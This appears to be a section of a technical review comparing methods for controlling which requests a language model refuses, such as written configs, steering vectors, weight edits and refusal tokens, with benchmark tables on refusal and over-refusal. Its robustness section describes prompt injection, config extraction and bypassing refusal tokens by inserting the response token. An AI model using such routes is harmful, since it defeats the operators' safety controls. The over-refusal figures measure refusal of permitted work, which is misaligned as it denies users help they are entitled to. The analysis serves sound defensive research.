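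The researchers tested categories of requests that ordinary models answer but a service for children might refuse: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. "Wrongly refused" in this table is the refusal rate on requests outside the active categories.

| Llama-3.1-8B | One category: refused | Wrongly refused | Four categories: refused | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 76.7% | 10.2% | 44.5% | 13.9% |
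| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 7.3% | 98.9% | 6.1% |
| Five learned vectors per category | 99.8% | 4.3% | 100% | 1.8% |

Written instructions became much less effective as the number of rules grew, but the learned vectors did not. The low rates of wrong refusal are good evidence that the vectors are specific to their categories. But alcohol and betting are probably easier to separate than hate and violence, and the training and test prompts came from the same generating process. The vectors also learn a fixed refusal, so they would make the model decline to write the publisher's story about friends going out for a drink, rather than write it with the friends having coffee.

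### Refusal tokens

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) train a model once and then adjust it with thresholds. Each refusal in their training data begins with a special token for its category, and each ordinary answer begins with a token for responding. The trained model generates one of these tokens first, so the probability of a category token indicates how likely the model is to give that kind of refusal.

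For a category k with threshold Tₖ, the software makes the model start with that category's token if it is the most likely refusal token and

P(k | request) > Tₖ

Suppose that, for some request, the model assigns a probability of 0.75 to the respond token, 0.15 to the refusal token for violence and 0.10 to the one for hate. The model refuses if the threshold for violence is 0.1 and answers if it is 0.2. The violence threshold doesn't affect requests for which hate is the most likely refusal token.

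The experiments used a Llama-3 8B model and the five kinds of refusal in the CoCoNot benchmark. The researchers lowered the thresholds for two of them to 0.1, and compared this with lowering the threshold of a model that has one token for all refusals:

| Requests refused | Category tokens, no threshold | Two thresholds at 0.1 | Single token at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as human (adjusted) | 85.2% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
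| Indeterminate questions (adjusted) | 85.6% | 93.6% | 88.5% |
| Incomplete requests | 88.8% | 90.1% | 95.0% |
| Unsupported requests | 85.4% | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Unsafe requests | 99.2% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Requests the model should answer | 11.6% | 11.9% | 22.8% |

The category thresholds mostly had their effect where the researchers intended and hardly increased over-refusal, while the single threshold raised it from that model's starting rate of 13.3% to 22.8%. The results show that a model can refuse more unanswerable questions without refusing more of everything else. However, the researchers didn't test whether hate and violence can have separate thresholds, because all harmful requests are in a single category, one of five.

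The token also doesn't fully determine the answer. When tested without a threshold, the single-token model answered after 29 of 1,048 refusal tokens and refused after 46 of 323 response tokens. Many of the answers after a refusal token were about the model's own opinions, and in these it gave a disclaimer and then summarised what others think.

### One studio policy in every method

The studio's config in CoSApien allows graphic fights, blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Each method can express a different part of that rule.

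A category vector for violence can only move the general threshold. Suppose the toy model from earlier, which refuses requests with a projection above 2.12, gives a request for a bloody fight 2.4 and one for a severed limb 2.6. Steering with α = −0.4 lowers these to 2.0 and 2.2, so the model allows the fight and refuses the severed limb, as the studio wants. But if a grim battle without severed limbs starts at 2.7, no α can allow it and still refuse the severed limb, because steering keeps the requests in the same order.

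A gate can separate scenes with severed limbs from other violent scenes if their activations differ. An engineer would compare requests involving severed limbs with requests for fights and blood, and turn on refusal steering only for the first group. Another rule could reduce refusal for the remaining violent requests. This covers most of the policy, but the gate responds to the request, not the finished scene. If a user asks for the end of a duel without mentioning limbs, the model may still describe one being cut off. A request that ends with "and nobody loses a limb" might trigger the gate unnecessarily.

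To make a weight edit like the one in *C-ΔΘ*, the studio would train one copy of the model to refuse requests for severed limbs and another to comply, and train both to write ordinary fights. The difference between the two copies' weights could in principle contain the whole rule, including how to end a duel without dismemberment if the training data shows it. But the published edits raised refusal well outside the categories they targeted, and nobody has tried one on a distinction this fine.

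Refusal tokens require a category for severed limbs to be defined before training. If the model has only a general violence token, adjusting its threshold has the same limitation as using the category vector. The learned vectors of Peng and colleagues could be trained later for severed limbs alone, with fights among the examples where the model's behavior should not change, but they could only make the model refuse.

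A written config can state a rule, its exception and what the model should do instead. For example, it can allow fights and blood but not severed limbs, and tell the model to describe a different injury when a scene calls for a severed limb. That last instruction is useful because game writers rarely want a refusal, and no other method here can adopt it without new training examples. However, the model may not follow the config, and the CoSAlign model had trouble with mixed requests like these.

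### Costs and side effects

| Method | A new setting takes | Added work per request | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written config | A few sentences | Reading the config | Whoever controls the system prompt |
| Steering vector | Dozens of prompts and a search for layer and α | Adding a vector, in software that permits it | Whoever runs the model |
| Gated steering | Hundreds of prompts per category and a threshold search | The same, plus one check | Whoever runs the model |
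| Weight edit | Minutes of arithmetic or some fine-tuning, and a search for α | None | Whoever holds the weights |
| Refusal tokens | A new threshold, or fine-tuning for a new category | One comparison | Whoever controls token selection |

The first column leaves out the initial training that CoSA and refusal tokens require. CoSA's training is the larger investment, so CoSA makes the most sense for a developer with many customers. A studio with one model and one policy would spend far less on a gate.

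Reading a config takes a little compute. Peng and colleagues used written instructions of about 100 tokens per category, compared with five learned vectors. When many requests share a system prompt, serving software can usually store and reuse the computation for it, which removes much of the difference.

Each setting of a weight edit needs its own copy of the changed weights. Multiplying the edit by a new α changes its strength, but swapping the weights between requests would usually be too slow. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) describes a related problem with LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights. According to the paper, LoRA safety training adds no overhead when the model is served, but adjusting its strength flexibly requires running both the aligned and the unaligned model. The paper proposes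 small attached modules that reuse the main model's activations, so that an operator can adjust the strength in a single pass.

These approaches can't be ranked by their measured side effects, because the studies used partly different tests of ability. To measure over-refusal, *C-ΔΘ* and the gating experiments mostly used everyday instructions, while the CoSA tests count helpful answers to risky but allowed requests, which are far harder.

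### Robustness and authority over settings

A config is text, so a user can try to override it with more text. Zhang and colleagues name two attacks. In prompt injection, a user tries to alter the config, and in prompt extraction, a user tries to reveal it. They describe their models as robust, but their evidence comes from the four sets of harmful requests mentioned above, which don't directly test either attack. They expect training models to rank system instructions above user messages would help. But that training doesn't by itself teach a model to follow configs. GPT-4o-mini, which they believe had received it, scored lower when they added a config and examples to its prompt.

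Text in the conversation can't remove a steering vector. Herbster and colleagues steered a model back towards honesty while its system prompt still instructed it to deceive. But steering can weaken resistance to disguised requests, as Goyal and Daumé found when they used it to reduce over-refusal. Weight edits that raise refusal seem to resist such requests better. In *C-ΔΘ*, Llama-3.1-8B refused 32.0% of 500 disguised requests before editing and between 53.4% and 92.4% afterwards, depending on the category of the edit. However, those attacks weren't designed against the edited models, and much of the gain probably reflects a general increase in refusal.

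Who can change the setting matters as much as how well it resists users, because a control that can allow fictional violence could also allow things that no customer should have. In CoSA, an authorised person at the customer, such as a safety expert at the studio, submits a config for the model provider to review. The provider makes any changes it considers necessary and puts the approved version into the system prompt behind an interface for that customer. The studio's writers and players use the interface but can't edit the config or access the controllable model directly.

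PACT moves part of this review into training. Si and colleagues included configs that try to permit a globally forbidden risk and trained the model to treat them as instructions to reject. This protects against a careless reviewer, but a clever enough prompt might get around it because it is learned behaviour. For refusal tokens, Jain and colleagues note that a user who could insert the response token might bypass the control, so an interface shouldn't give users access to that token.

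Written configs have the advantage that a reviewer can read them and see what the customer is asking for, although that isn't sufficient because models often break them. Nobody can tell from a steering vector's 4,096 numbers whether it permits blood or something worse, so a provider that accepted vectors or weight edits from customers would have to test each one. None of these reviews apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

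### Direct comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest direct comparison. They tried to make two Gemma-2 models work 500 concepts into their answers to ordinary instructions. A judge gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

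| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.165 |

Difference of means, the usual way to compute a refusal direction, did far worse than prompting, and the gap was wider on the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while difference of means stayed near 0.24 on both.

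In a separate test of recognising concepts in text, difference of means did best. It ranked a passage containing the concept above one without it 94% of the time, compared with 93% for a prompted model. These simple vectors detected concepts well even though they were poor at producing them, which is a good argument for using them in gates.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) disputes the low score for sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, and steering with those features came close to the LoRA result. That is a large improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

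*AxBench* tests adding a topic to an answer, which is a different task from deciding whether to answer. It doesn't measure refusal or compare harm categories. Refusal may also be unusually easy to steer, because models already have a strong direction for it. We therefore can't assume that its ranking applies to the studio's problem.

The studies that involve categories each leave out part of the comparison. Peng and colleagues tested prompting and fine-tuning but not steering. *C-ΔΘ* tested steering, gates, weight edits and fine-tuning, but not a written policy. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared a weight edit with a prompt, but for only one kind of harm. Jain and colleagues list more capabilities for refusal tokens than for system prompts or activation steering, but in a checklist of features rather than an experiment.

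### A matched experiment

For a fair comparison, researchers would take one recent open-weight model and make a second version of it with CoSA-style training. They would give every method the same policies, the same examples of allowed and disallowed requests for each policy, and the same amount of computation for tuning. The baseline would be the original model with a carefully written config. They would compare this baseline with a category vector, a gate, a weight edit, refusal tokens, and the trained version with the same config. They should also put a general refusal direction behind the same gate as a control.

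Some policies should cover whole categories, and others, like the studio's, should allow part of a category and disallow the rest. None should appear in the CoSA-style training. Each policy would need allowed, disallowed and mixed requests, and requests from neighbouring categories that the setting should not affect. The test should also include disguised requests, attempts to rewrite the config, and long conversations in which, for example, a severed limb appears in the tenth answer.

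The researchers would tune each method on separate prompts until the same share of answers broke the policy, say 2%, then compare how helpful the methods were on allowed requests. A written config has no α to adjust, so they would need several versions, from lenient to strict. The test would also have to be much larger than CoSApien. Distinguishing a violation rate of 8% from one of 4% takes roughly 550 disallowed requests per method by the usual statistical standards. People should judge at least the mixed requests, since automatic judges struggle with them.

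If gates matched the trained model on whole categories but not on narrower details such as severed limbs, an operator could choose between them by how detailed its policy is. If the original model did just as well with only a good prompt, most operators would have little reason to use anything else.
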